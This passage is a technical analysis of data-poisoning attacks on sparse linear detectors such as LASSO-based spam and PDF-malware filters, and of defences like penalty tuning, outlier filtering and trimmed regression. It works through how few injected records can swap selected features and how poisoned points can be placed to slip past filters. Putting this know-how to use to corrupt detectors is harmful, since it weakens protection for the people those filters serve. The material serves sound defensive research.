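The proof relies on a tie, so a solver that always preferred the first copy would give the same answer with and without the record. But the instability remains when there are no ties. Suppose two keywords occur together in every file except one harmless file, which contains only the first. LASSO then has a single solution, with a weight of 0 on the first keyword and 0.6 on the second. If an attacker injects two files labelled harmless that contain only the second keyword, the weights become 0.455 and 0, so LASSO selects the first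 keyword instead of the second. Two files are still enough if the rest of the data set is ten times as large. On the larger data set, the elastic net keeps both keywords, and their weights change from 0.27 and 0.39 to 0.38 and 0.27.

Uniform stability is a demanding standard because a single awkward data set can violate it. Smith and Thakurta cite the theorem but avoid it by asking whether the selected set is stable on a particular data set. As described earlier, it can be if the features are distinct enough. They also offer a way to stabilise any selection method, in which the owner runs the method on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the most frequent selection. If an attacker has added 15 files to 30,000 and each subsample takes 1% of them, 86% of the subsamples contain no injected file. If she has added 1,500, each subsample of about 300 contains about 15 injected files on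 average, and subsampling gives little protection. Near-duplicate features remain a problem in either case, since the method may select different ones on different subsamples.

When features are highly correlated, disagreement over which ones to select is informative. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes reporting several stable models instead of one, along with the features that can replace each other in them. A detector's owner could use this list to tell a harmless swap of two near-duplicates from a change in what the detector measures.

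### What the theorem means by sparse

The elastic net also sets weights to zero, but it is uniformly stable. *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms* (Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio, 2009) proves this from the shape of the penalty. If two different weight vectors fit about equally well, the squared part of the penalty is smaller at their midpoint than its average over the two vectors, so it favors a single solution. The absolute-value part can be constant between the two vectors, as it is between the copies above, and the proof does not cover a penalty with only that part.

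So stability conflicts with dropping redundant features, and zero weights do no harm in themselves. The elastic net can drop a useless feature, but it keeps both of two identical useful ones.

The guarantee is too weak to protect a small detector, however. In the notation used here, and with one record replaced rather than removed, Wibisono and colleagues' bound is

β = 4L²κ / (λ(1 − ρ))

where κ is the largest possible sum of squared feature values in a record, and L is the largest rate at which the loss can change with the prediction. The PDF detector had 114 features between 0 and 1, so κ is 114. L is at least 1, since the loss changes at that rate when the prediction is 0. With ρ = 0.5 and the illustrative λ = 3 for 300 files, β is at least 304, while a detector that predicted 0 for every file would have a loss of only 0.5. If λ grew in proportion to the data, the bound would fall to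 0.5 at about 180,000 files. For ridge it is half as large, which is still far too high to be useful. This may be part of the reason why the elastic net's selection collapsed about as fast as LASSO's in that experiment, despite the theorem in its favour.

### What LASSO does protect against

Xu and colleagues start from a different problem. Someone may add a disturbance δ_j to the column of each feature j, as long as its length ‖δ_j‖ is at most c. The learner wants the weights with the smallest error under the worst such disturbance. For fixed weights, the disturbances change the predictions by the sum of the w_jδ_j, whose length cannot exceed c‖w‖₁. The worst case reaches this limit, because every δ_j can be chosen so that its effect points the same way as the residuals. The worst error is therefore exactly

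‖y − Xw‖ + c‖w‖₁

Minimising this gives the same solutions as LASSO once the penalty strength is converted. The error here is not squared, so LASSO's penalty λ corresponds to c = λ/‖r‖, where r is the vector of residuals.

The entry condition can therefore also be stated in terms of disturbances. The smallest disturbance that removes a feature's correlation with the residuals has length |x_j·r|/‖r‖. LASSO leaves the feature out when |x_j·r| ≤ λ, which means that a disturbance of length c or less could make it irrelevant. A selected feature must remain useful under every disturbance within that limit.

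For 300 files with λ = 3 and squared residuals that average 0.1, c is about 0.55. On the PDF detector's scale, the disturbance could change a keyword's count by about 11 in one file or by about 0.6 in every file, and it could do this to all the keywords at once.

Other penalties correspond to other limits on the disturbance. If the limit applies to the whole table rather than to each column, the result is equivalent to ridge regression. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) interprets the elastic net as protection against both kinds of disturbance together. The two penalty strengths set how much of each kind it allows for.

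### Why both results hold

In robust regression, the learner picks the weights before the worst-case disturbance is applied, whereas a poisoner changes the data before the learner fits the weights. The equivalence is still useful to the owner under poisoning, because if an attacker has moved each column by at most c, the LASSO weights w fitted to the altered data have an error on the original data of at most the fitted error plus c‖w‖₁.

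The robustness result limits the error but not the choice of features. With two identical columns, the solutions (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) have the same residuals and penalty, so they are equally good under the worst disturbance. LASSO can switch from one to the other without violating the robustness result, but under the stability theorem this switch is the largest possible failure.

The results also concern different changes to the data from those made by poisoning. An injected record is like a row of zeros, including its label, that the attacker has filled in. A single unit row changes the target's column by a length of 1, which exceeds the 0.55 in the example, and 15 of them change it by 3.9. Injected records also change the labels, which the equivalence assumes are correct. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) makes the same distinction between robust optimisation, which deals with small deviations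 from the recorded data, and robust statistics, which deals with gross corruption of some of it. LASSO belongs to the first tradition, and poisoning is usually a problem of the second kind.

### Sampling noise and coordinated records

Xiao and colleagues suggest another reason a LASSO penalty fails to protect the model. The penalty reduces variance, which is how much the fitted model changes from one random training set to another, but poisoning adds bias, which shifts the model consistently in one direction.

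A simple calculation supports the distinction. Suppose each clean record randomly adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from a useless feature's correlation with the labels. With 300 records, the correlation typically ends up about 17 away from zero. Fifteen coordinated records, or 5% as many, all push it in the same direction and move it by 15, which is no more than ordinary noise. With 30,000 records, the noise is only about 173 because the random contributions partly cancel, but a 5% attack moves the correlation by 1,500. A penalty just large enough to keep out noise therefore gives less protection against a fixed share of poisoned data as the training set grows.

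But a penalty can reduce bias from an attack, and the explanation goes too far if it implies otherwise. LASSO subtracts λ from the correlation regardless of where it came from, so in the larger data set a λ of 1,500 plus an allowance for noise would keep the feature out. The same λ would add bias of its own by taking at least 0.05 off the weight of every useful feature (if the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale). The explanation also doesn't account for the difference between LASSO and ridge, because both penalties lower variance. It does predict that the best λ should be larger under attack than for clean data.

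### Choosing the penalty under attack

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested how much the choice of λ matters. They had introduced the approach in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), and *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) was a case study limited to the ridge penalty. The 2023 experiments used the handwritten digits described earlier, photographs of clothing (trousers versus pullovers) and small colour photographs (aeroplanes versus frogs). The digits and clothing had 784 features each, and the colour photographs had 3,072. The attacker replaced training images, 350 at a time, with images that had flipped labels and optimised pixels. The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

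They fitted logistic regression with each penalty and compared four ways of setting λ:

| How the owner sets λ | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low error | Error rises steeply |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low error | Error rises steeply |
| Fixed at a very large value | Higher error, most of all on the colour photographs | Error rises moderately |
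| Adjusted on trusted images as the attack grows | About the same error as with no penalty | Error rises moderately |

The results were similar for the LASSO and ridge penalties, which is evidence that sparsity does not explain the increase in error. Choosing λ on clean data overstates the harm from poisoning, while fixing λ at a very large value understates it and hides the model's higher error when there is no attack.

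The adjustment requires trusted data. In ordinary cross-validation, the held-out part of the training set also contains injected samples, so a model scores better when its predictions match them.

A small example shows the difference. Take 300 clean samples with two uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1. One is useful, with a true weight of 0.5, and the other is useless. The attacker adds 30 unit rows for the useless one. Ignoring noise, three values of λ give:

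| λ | Weight of useful feature | Weight of useless feature | Added squared error on trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.0083 |
| 13.6 | 0.455 | 0.050 | 0.0045 |
| 30 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.0100 |

Cross-validation on the poisoned data picks λ = 0, because the useless feature predicts the labels of the injected rows in the held-out data. Choosing λ on trusted data gives 13.6, which nearly halves the added error but leaves the useless feature in the model. Removing that feature would take a λ of 30, and the damage to the useful feature would outweigh the gain.

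This probably explains why the stability index kept falling even when the owner adjusted λ. The ridge and LASSO penalties protected predictions about equally well, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that ridge kept the ranking of features more stable when λ was very large.

More trusted data did not always help. The researchers used 500 trusted images for the digits and the clothing and 1,000 for the colour photographs, then varied these numbers. When the owner adjusted λ, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error on the digits and clothing, but a higher one on the colour photographs. The attacker in these experiments can see the trusted images, so she also learns more from a larger set about the data she wants the model to get wrong. A real owner would try to keep the set secret, and could then expect to gain more from enlarging it.

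A very small trusted set gives too coarse an estimate of error to choose between similar values of λ. A set a tenth the size of the PDF detector's training set would hold 30 files, and at a true error of 20%, the measured error would typically be off by seven percentage points.

The benefit of adjusting λ is less certain than it appears from the curves. When λ can change, the attacker faces a harder search, and some of the apparent protection may arise because the gradient method finds a weaker attack than the best one available. The researchers also do not compare their method with training on the trusted images alone, which no injected sample could affect. With 500 clean images, that approach might be competitive at high levels of poisoning.

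### Small feature sets and evasion

A detector with few features may also be easier to evade after training. Suppose a linear filter flags any message that scores above 1, and a spam message scores 2. The spammer has to remove two words if the filter is sparse and the score comes from four words with weights of 0.5, but ten if the filter is dense and the score comes from twenty words with weights of 0.1.

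The comparison changes if the attacker can alter every feature, but only slightly. A shift of t in each feature lowers the score by up to t‖w‖₁, which is 2t for both filters. The LASSO penalty limits the effect of such shifts, as in the robust-regression result. Spammers and malware authors can usually add or drop whole words and keywords but have to keep the rest of the message or program working, and dense weights are better suited to that situation.

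Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, found that reducing the number of features can make a classifier much more vulnerable to evasion, especially when attackers can replace one feature with a similar one. A spammer can use a synonym or change a few letters in a word. If the filter has kept "credit" and dropped "loan" because the two carry the same information in clean training data, the spammer can switch to "loan" with almost no effort. The two words stop carrying the same information once spammers respond to the filter. Li and Vorobeychik's remedy keeps a penalty that favours few features and adds a model of how attackers will respond, so that the learner can weigh the benefit of dropping a feature against the evasion it would allow.

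Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) account for evasion when selecting features in *Adversarial Feature Selection Against Evasion Attacks*. They score each candidate set of features by the accuracy of a classifier trained on it, plus a weighted measure of how much an attacker would have to change malicious items to evade that classifier. The weight sets how much accuracy the owner will give up for security. Their method is a wrapper that either starts with no features and adds the best one at each step, or starts with all of them and removes the worst. They tested it on spam and malware detection and found that it could make classifiers harder to evade than ordinary selection does.

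The method is slow because selecting 30 of 114 features by adding one at a time means scoring 2,985 candidate sets, and scoring each set requires training a new classifier and simulating an attack on it. This is practical for the PDF detector but not for Monarch's 50 million features. The method also relies on the training data being trustworthy. An attacker who can poison the data could distort both parts of the score, for instance by making a feature that she can change freely look hard to change.

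The near-duplicates that let a poisoner switch LASSO's selection thus also give an evader a substitute for whichever feature LASSO keeps.

### Dense weights, mixed penalties or a tuned λ

For an owner who mainly wants to limit the rise in error, the best evidence supports adjusting λ on trusted data, whether the model uses LASSO or ridge. Giving up sparsity would help much less. In the PDF experiment, ridge did only slightly better than LASSO on error, and Moreira Costa and colleagues' attack made a ridge spam filter's probabilities almost useless.

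For an owner who cares about which features the detector uses, the evidence favours dense weights. Ridge kept the more stable ranking in both the PDF and the image experiments, it satisfies the stability theorem, and it leaves an evader more features to deal with. Memory is less of an obstacle than it was for Monarch's designers, since 50 million weights at eight bytes each take up about 400 megabytes. But dense weights also make it easier for a new token to enter the model. A token needed about 21 pages to enter Monarch's model under the LASSO penalty, while under a ridge penalty a single page gives it some weight, roughly 0.05 if λ is 10 and the model was undecided about the page. An owner could partly offset this by ignoring tokens that occur on only a few pages.

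The elastic net is a sensible compromise in theory, but the PDF experiment gives it little support, at least with ρ = 0.5. Its effect also depends on how the owner sets λ, because a feature enters the elastic net when its correlation exceeds λρ. If the owner switches from LASSO to ρ = 0.5 and keeps λ at 20, the threshold drops to 10, and the feature that needed 18 unit rows to enter from a correlation of 3 now needs only 8. If he also raises λ to 40, the threshold stays at 20, and the squared penalty adds to the protection he already had. However, this shrinks the useful weights more, and he would need trusted data to tell whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

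## Filtering out the injected samples, and attacks built to pass the filter

Changing the penalty leaves the injected records in the training data. An owner can also try to find and remove them before fitting the model, for example with an outlier detector, which flags records unlike the rest. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that this easily defeats the attack of Xiao and colleagues, because an "embarrassingly simple" outlier detector can spot the injected points.

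### Why the optimised points stand out

In the one-feature example from the PDF experiment, the attack pushed the sample's value to its limit. Frederickson and colleagues repeated Xiao and colleagues' two-feature illustration with LASSO, and the injected point again ended up at the edge of the permitted range.

The point therefore blends in but has little effect if that edge lies among the honest records, and does a lot of damage but is easy to find if the edge lies far outside them. Frederickson and colleagues object that the attacker in the illustration sets this edge arbitrarily. This is a good objection for word counts in email, which have no natural upper limit. It is weaker for the PDF detector, which caps every keyword count at 20, so no file can fall outside the range. An injected PDF might still stand out by having dozens of keywords at the cap, but Frederickson and colleagues did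 not test PDF files.

### Two injected points among forty honest ones

They used three public data sets. Spambase contains the emails described earlier. The credit approval data give 15 facts about each applicant to a Japanese credit company, and the congressional voting data record how 435 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 16 issues in 1984, from which the model predicts their party. The researchers standardised the features and used LASSO with an averaged penalty of 0.1. For each data set they generated two points with the original attack, mixed them with 40 honest records and scored all 42 with four detectors:

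- A distance threshold rejects a record if its nearest neighbour is farther away than a set distance.
- A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around normal records and flags anything outside it.
- An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly until each record is alone, and flags records that need few splits.
- The local outlier factor compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are.

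The distance threshold, the support vector machine and the isolation forest gave the two injected points the highest scores on all three data sets. Random scores would put those points in the top two places once in 861 tries.

The permitted ranges probably made detection easier. In Spambase, 54 of the features are percentages of an email's words or characters, and each could go from 0 to 100. If a word's share has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a value of 100 is about 200 standard deviations from the mean. The ranges even allow an email in which "free" and "business" each make up 100% of the words, which a simple check for impossible values would catch.

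Ranking the injected points highly is also not enough to detect them, because the owner has to choose a cut-off before knowing which records are injected, and 40 honest records are too few to estimate reliably how many others would exceed it. Even if 7% of all honest records scored higher than the injected points, a sample of 40 would contain none of those records about one time in twenty. In Monarch's training set of 400,000 pages, 7% is 28,000 honest pages, more than the 20,000 pages in a 5% attack.

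### A penalty for standing out

Frederickson and colleagues then improved the attack. Their attacker maximises

W − φΛ

where W is the original score, Λ measures how much the injected point stands out, and φ sets how much she cares about that. In the version they tested, Λ is zero as long as the point is within a chosen distance of an honest record, and infinite beyond it. The honest data then determine where the point has to stop. They also considered a penalty that grows with the distance to the k-th nearest record, but the search often got stuck at a local maximum because the k-th nearest record kept changing.

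With the permitted distance set to 1, the injected points almost never received the highest outlier score, and they usually scored much lower than before. This was also true of the other detectors, although the penalty is modeled only on the distance threshold. When the researchers raised the permitted distance from 0 to 10, the outlier scores generally rose along with the attack's strength.

The result on the voting data is less convincing. After standardising, changing a vote from yes to no moves a record by at least 2, so two different voting records are never within a distance of 1. An injected point that close to a real record must either be a copy of it or contain fractional votes, which an owner could reject immediately. A copy with the wrong label would be harder to catch, since these detectors compare feature values and not labels. But Xiao and colleagues used copies with flipped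 labels as their random attack, and these did much less damage than optimised points.

To measure the trade-off in terms of accuracy, Frederickson and colleagues injected one point into 50 honest ones from an artificial data set with two features. They averaged the results over 50 runs:

| Situation | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | – |
| Attack, no filter | 87.8% | 8.3 |
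| Attack, filter with a distance limit of 5 | 93.9% | 2.2 |
| Attack, filter with a distance limit of 3 | 94.2% | 1.9 |
| Attack, filter with a distance limit of 1 | 94.1% | 2.0 |

The attacker in this test measures distance the same way the filter does. Her point gets through if it is within the owner's limit; otherwise the filter removes it and the attack has no effect. Even when she chose her distance well, the filter prevented about three-quarters of the loss.

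Limits of 1, 3 and 5 gave almost the same accuracy, so the figures hardly support Frederickson and colleagues' conclusion that a strict limit is better for the owner in this case. The injected point apparently did most of its damage at distances above 5, where even a loose filter would remove it.

They also acknowledge that a strict filter rejects new records as outliers when legitimate data drift. This would be a serious problem for a system like Monarch because the features of spam change quickly. The filter would reject pages from new spam campaigns, which are the most important ones for the model to learn from. The owner could let the filter adapt by comparing each new record with recently accepted ones, but then every injected record that gets through would extend the region in which the filter accepts the next one.

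Frederickson and colleagues also suggest that attacks on more robust learners should be easier to detect, because the attacker needs more extreme points for the same effect. They tested only LASSO, so this remains a conjecture. The argument also doesn't apply well to LASSO's choice of features. In the example with two near-duplicate keywords, two files were enough to make LASSO swap one keyword for the other, and each file was unusual only in lacking a keyword. None of the 2018 experiments measured which features LASSO selected.

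### Poisoned points in the middle of the data

An outlier filter works only if harmful records lie far from clean ones. Beta Poisoning, an attack on linear classifiers, instead combines real samples of one class into new points near the centre of that class and gives them the other class's label, so that no straight boundary can separate the two classes.

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that Beta Poisoning points lie unusually close together and designed four filters to exploit this. One flags records whose nearest neighbours are very close, and another flags records that have one class's label but lie near the centre of the other class. In tests on handwritten digits (4 versus 6) and small photographs (aeroplanes versus ships) with a poisoning rate of 20%, both of these filters flagged every injected image and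 no clean ones.

The perfect scores depend on well-chosen thresholds. Gulciftci and Gursoy picked the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which requires already knowing which images are injected. For the filter based on close neighbours, a distance between 3 and 5 worked best. Smaller distances missed injected images, and larger ones flagged honest images. Another filter, which compares the labels of near and more distant neighbours, did much worse. On the digits, about 45% of the images it flagged were honest. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade the filters to future work.

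Catching both kinds of attack takes at least two filters, because a distance threshold would accept tightly packed points near the centre of the data, while a close-neighbour filter would accept isolated points at the edge. Even both together could miss a small attack on feature selection. The close-neighbour filter averages the distance to the nearest 10% of the data set. If an attacker adds 41 identical unit rows to 300 honest records, each row's 34 nearest neighbours are all copies of it, and the average distance is zero. If she adds only five, which can be enough to bring in a feature already close to entering the model, each row has four copies among its 30 nearest neighbours, and the filter would probably miss the attack.

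Looking for near-identical records also has a cost in spam filtering, because real campaigns send the same message many times with small variations.

### The 2026 attack on regression defences

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (January 2026) tests the trade-off on more data and against stronger defences. The attacker knows the training data, the features and the model, but not the defence. She designs her records against an unprotected model, and the researchers check whether they get past each defence. She can choose both features and labels and may control up to 45% of the training set. The researchers consider such large shares realistic when the data come from sensors or other connected devices, because many of these devices are the same product and share the same flaw.

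The attacker weighs damage to the model against the risk of detection, with priorities that can range from caring only about damage to caring almost only about stealth. A record counts as risky if its error under the clean model would look unusual. Frederickson and colleagues instead measured how far a record lies from its neighbours.

The experiments used linear regression on four data sets, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random splits:

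| What the model predicts | Training records | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates on loans | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| House prices in Boston | 253 | 13 |
| Energy use of household appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

Five existing defences were tested. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the records with the smallest errors, and Huber regression limits the influence of large errors. SEVER removes records that would shift the weights in a suspicious way. Proda fits models to many small random groups of records and keeps the model with the lowest error. DUTI uses a small trusted set to find the training records that contribute most to the model's errors on that set.

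Even when the attacker made no effort to hide, some of these defences reduced the test error only if poisoned records made up less than about 15% of the training set, and increased it at higher shares. Against the stealthiest attack, most defences gave worse predictions than no defence. But the stealthier attacks did less damage to an unprotected model.

A small example shows how a filter can make things worse. A model has one feature, which is always 1, so without a penalty the best weight is the average label. Of 100 honest records, 50 are labelled 1 and 50 are labelled 0, so the weight is 0.5. An attacker adds 40 records labelled 0, each identical to an honest one, and the weight falls to 50/140 = 0.36. Records labelled 1 now have an error of 0.64, and those labelled 0 have an error of 0.36. An owner who knows that 40 records are poisoned and discards the 40 with the largest errors will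 remove only honest records. This leaves 10 records labelled 1 out of 100, and the weight drops to 0.1.

The researchers explain TRIM's failures the same way. Once there are enough poisoned records, the model fits them better than it fits some of the honest ones. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they exceeded about 24% of the data, even though it was given the number of poisoned records.

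The experimental settings probably also contributed to the poor results. Because the poisoned share went up to 45%, the researchers considered strong defences that reject 40% of all records. If only 5% of the records are poisoned, at least 35% of the data is honest records that such a defence discards. When the attack is very stealthy and does little harm, losing that many honest records may well be worse than the attack. An owner who expected 5% poisoning would reject far fewer records, and the experiments do not show how well the defences would work in that case.

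The researchers propose their own defence, BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression to get a predicted label and a standard deviation for each record. It keeps records whose labels are close to the prediction. When poisoned records conflict with clean ones, the estimated noise increases and the accepted band widens, so BayesClean does not have to reject a fixed share of records. It also needs no trusted data. It did about as well as the other defences against small, aggressive attacks, and better than most of them once poisoned records exceeded 20% to 30% of the data. DUTI also did well because it uses a trusted set, except on the Boston house price data.

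BayesClean's rule appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it accepts a record if |y| ≤ |μ + cσ|, where y is the label, μ the prediction, σ the prediction's standard deviation and c a constant. With μ = −5, σ = 1 and c = 0.5, it rejects a label of −5, which matches the prediction, and accepts a label of 0. The intended rule is presumably |y − μ| ≤ cσ, which fits the description in the text.

Even with that correction, c = 0.5 is very strict. If honest errors follow a bell curve, only about 38% of honest records fall within half a standard deviation of the prediction. BayesClean also had an advantage in these tests because the attacker did not know about it, and none of the tests included an attacker who designs her records to stay within its band.

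These results concern prediction error, not feature selection. The researchers normally allow for a ridge penalty, but cross-validation gave such a small value that they set it to zero. The model therefore gave weight to essentially every feature, and they did not track how the ranking of features changed. The experiments are good evidence that filters based on errors can fail, but they do not show whether a stealthy attack would change which features LASSO selects.

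### Rejecting records that make the model worse

A filter can also judge a record by its effect on the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, call this method "reject on negative impact". To test a new email, they draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from an existing pool. They train SpamBayes on the 20 messages with and without the new email and count how many more validation messages it misclassifies when the email is included. They repeat this five times and reject the email if the average increase is large.

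The method was tested on a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once SpamBayes has learned these emails as spam, it treats the words in legitimate messages as signs of spam. Each attack email caused SpamBayes to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate validation messages on average, out of about 25. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test caused more than 4.4 additional errors on average. A threshold between the two values therefore caught every attack email without flagging any of the ordinary spam.

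Dictionary emails are easy to filter out, however. One of the dictionaries has 98,568 words, and when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as the rest of the training data combined. A limit on email length would also have stopped them. The method failed against the focused attack, in which the attacker uses words that she expects in one particular future email. This attack does little harm to other messages, so its effect does not show up in the validation set.

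The method also requires a clean pool of labelled messages. If 5% of the pool is already poisoned, a random sample of 20 messages contains at least one attack message 64% of the time. The owner would then compare two damaged filters, and a new attack email might seem harmless.

LASSO adds another difficulty because a single record may have no effect. With λ = 20 and a feature whose correlation is 16, one unit row raises the correlation to 17. The feature stays out of the model and no weight changes, so the row's measured impact is zero. An owner who tests five such rows one at a time against the same training data will accept them all, but together they bring the feature into the model.

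Testing each record on a small sample, as Nelson and colleagues did, increases the record's influence. If the owner scales λ down with the sample, λ is 1.33 for 20 records and the feature's average correlation is 1.07, so one unit row would be enough for LASSO to select it. But chance differences between samples of 20 can move the correlation by several units, and 20 records are far too few for choosing among thousands of features. Testing records in batches would help if the owner could guess which ones belong together, for instance because they came from the same account.

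Even then, the method measures only errors, so it could miss a swap between near-duplicate keywords. The owner would have to compare the selected features with and without the batch to notice such a swap.

### What changes if the attacker knows the filter

Filters work best against attackers who don't plan for them. The 2015 attack and the dictionary attack both produced records that were extreme in ways legitimate records rarely are, and simple checks found them. An attacker who expects a filter can do much better, even without knowing which one is used. Frederickson and colleagues designed their modified points around one detector, but the points scored low on others too, and the 2026 attack was not tuned to any of the defences it defeated. Keeping the choice of filter secret therefore seems to offer little protection.

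An attacker who knows the exact filter can place her records just inside its limits. In the toy experiment, staying within those limits reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to about 2. A filter thus restricts the damage each record can do, but she can compensate by injecting more.

A filter may not greatly increase the number of injected rows needed to change LASSO's selection. Suppose it accepts unit rows only if their value for the target feature is at most 0.25. With λ fixed at 20, the feature at 16 then needs 17 rows instead of 5, which raises the attacker's share of a training set with 300 honest records from 1.6% to 5.4%. This is an obstacle for someone with a few accounts, but a spammer who already writes most of the spam in the training data could easily supply that many rows.

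If every injected record can pass for an honest one, the owner can't remove the injected records by inspecting records individually without also losing honest data. Bursztein's advice to limit how much data any small group can supply would still help, because the limit doesn't depend on what the records contain.

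## Regression methods that select features reliably from corrupted data

An outlier filter removes suspicious records before the owner fits the model. Robust regression changes the fitting procedure so that a limited number of bad records cannot move the result far. Statisticians developed most of these methods to handle faulty measurements, and their usual standard, the breakdown point, doesn't measure what the owner of a detector most needs to know.

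### The breakdown point

A single corrupted sample can move a LASSO estimate arbitrarily far, so LASSO's breakdown point is 1/n. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) prove this in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* for corrupted samples that replace existing ones, not for samples added to the data.

In their proof, the replaced record has the value τ for one feature, zero for all the others, and the label γτ. A weight of γ on that feature fits the record perfectly, and its penalty does not depend on τ. A weight at least 1 below γ leaves an error of at least τ. When τ is large enough, the loss from this error exceeds the rest of the objective combined, so the LASSO weight must be close to γ, which the attacker can make as large as she likes. Other convex losses have the same weakness. For example, absolute-error regression and Huber regression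 also have a breakdown point of 1/n when combined with the LASSO penalty.

The proof assumes that labels can be arbitrarily large, but a detector's labels are +1 or −1. If all weights are zero, the LASSO objective is ½ per record, so at the solution the penalty λ‖w‖₁ can't exceed n/2. With 300 records and λ = 3, the absolute weights sum to at most 50, even if the attacker writes every record. Such a detector never breaks down in the formal sense, but Xiao and colleagues made its choice of features close to random with at most 15 files. A high breakdown point therefore protects against extremely large weights but provides little assurance about which features the model selects.

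### Leaving out the records that fit worst

Alfons and colleagues' remedy is sparse least trimmed squares, or sparse LTS. It minimises the LASSO objective over only the h records with the smallest squared residuals, and so has to find the best h records and the weights at the same time. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw three records at random and fit LASSO to them.
2. Compute the residual of every record and keep the h records with the smallest ones.
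3. Refit LASSO to those h records, and again keep the h records that fit best.
4. Do this from 500 random starts. After two rounds, continue with only the ten best, until each stops improving.

A round can't make the objective worse, so each start ends at a local minimum. Each start begins with only three records because a small draw is more likely to be clean. If a quarter of the data is corrupted, three random records are all clean 42% of the time, and at least one of 500 starts is almost certain to be clean. A final step estimates the noise, restores the records whose residuals are consistent with it and fits LASSO once more.

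The breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n. Alfons and colleagues recommend keeping three-quarters of the records, which gives about 25% whatever the number of features. They tested this on simulated data with 100 records, ten of them corrupted. The corrupted records had labels about 20 too high, and feature values around 50 where honest values average zero:

| Features (relevant) | Data | Relevant features LASSO missed | Relevant features sparse LTS missed | LASSO's prediction error | Sparse LTS's prediction error |
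|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (5) | Clean | 0% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 (5) | Corrupted | 71% | 0% | 2.53 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 (10) | Clean | 0% | 16% | 1.43 | 2.88 |
| 20,000 (10) | Corrupted | 83% | 9% | 5.57 | 2.57 |

Sparse LTS clearly does better on the corrupted data, but with 20,000 features it doubles the error on clean data. It also doesn't select the correct set of features. On the corrupted data with 1,000 features, it selected all five relevant ones along with about 20 irrelevant ones.

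In a harder test, Alfons and colleagues placed the corrupted records in a tight cluster, gave them labels that contradicted the true pattern, and varied the size of those labels. Sparse LTS had the lowest error at most label sizes. In both high-dimensional settings, however, its error jumped at an intermediate size, which an attacker who can simulate the fit would choose.

They also applied sparse LTS to real measurements of 22,283 genes in 59 cancer cell lines, which nobody had tampered with. Sparse LTS flagged 13 cell lines as outliers and selected 33 genes, while LASSO selected 52, and only three genes were on both lists.

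### TRIM and poisoned regression

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2018) proposed TRIM, one of the defences tested in the previous section. With a LASSO model, TRIM is nearly the same as the sparse LTS algorithm, but it starts from a random subset of the records. This subset is about as large as the clean data and will usually contain some poisoned records. In all the paper's experiments, the mean squared error with TRIM was within 1% of that of a model trained without poisoning.

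This result depends on the owner knowing how much of the data is poisoned. TRIM keeps n/(1 + ε̂) of the n records, where ε̂ is the owner's estimate of the ratio of poisoned to clean records. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports tests with estimates from 0 to 0.10. The error rose both when the estimate was too low, which left poisoned records in, and when it was too high, which made TRIM discard clean ones. As the previous section showed, TRIM can fail even when the estimate is correct.

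Stealthy poisoning can also work against sparse LTS. Suppose honest residuals are normally distributed with a mean square of 0.1, so that about a quarter of them exceed 0.36 in absolute value. A unit row has a residual of 1, so sparse LTS would discard it among the first. But an attacker can add features that the model already uses, so that it predicts 0.65 for a record labelled 1. The residual is then 0.35, and the record probably stays in. With λ = 20 and the target feature's correlation at 16, the attacker needs about twelve such records instead of five unit rows. This estimate ignores how trimming changes the honest records' contribution to the correlation.

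Two related methods change the model rather than the trimming rule. *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* (2016) applies trimming to sparse logistic regression, the kind of model that Monarch used. In simulations with 200 features and up to a tenth of the records corrupted, the trimmed version estimated the true weights more closely than the ordinary LASSO version did. According to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, a 2017 method by Chang Liu and colleagues assumes that the table of features has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all the columns, and projects the data onto those patterns before fitting. Near-duplicate keywords make this assumption more plausible. However, each pattern mixes many keywords, so a regression on the patterns does not by itself give the owner a short list of features.

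### Why choosing the best-fitting records can fail

Trimming by residuals approximates an exhaustive search that tries every subset of records with every set of k features, then keeps the combination with the smallest error. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013) show in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* that the exhaustive search can also fail.

In their example, each of the k relevant features has a weight of 1, and the noise contributes as much to the labels as the features do. The attacker's rows contain zeros for every relevant feature and one false feature that predicts their labels perfectly. If the search keeps these rows, it can discard an equal number of honest rows, along with their noise. It then has to swap one relevant feature for the false one, but this adds little error when k is large. The search therefore picks the wrong features once there are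 about 4/k corrupted rows for every honest one, or about 4% of the data when k is 100. (The printed theorem has 3/(k + 1) instead of 4/k, but the last inequality in the proof fails at that value for k of 4 or more. The correction doesn't change the order of magnitude.)

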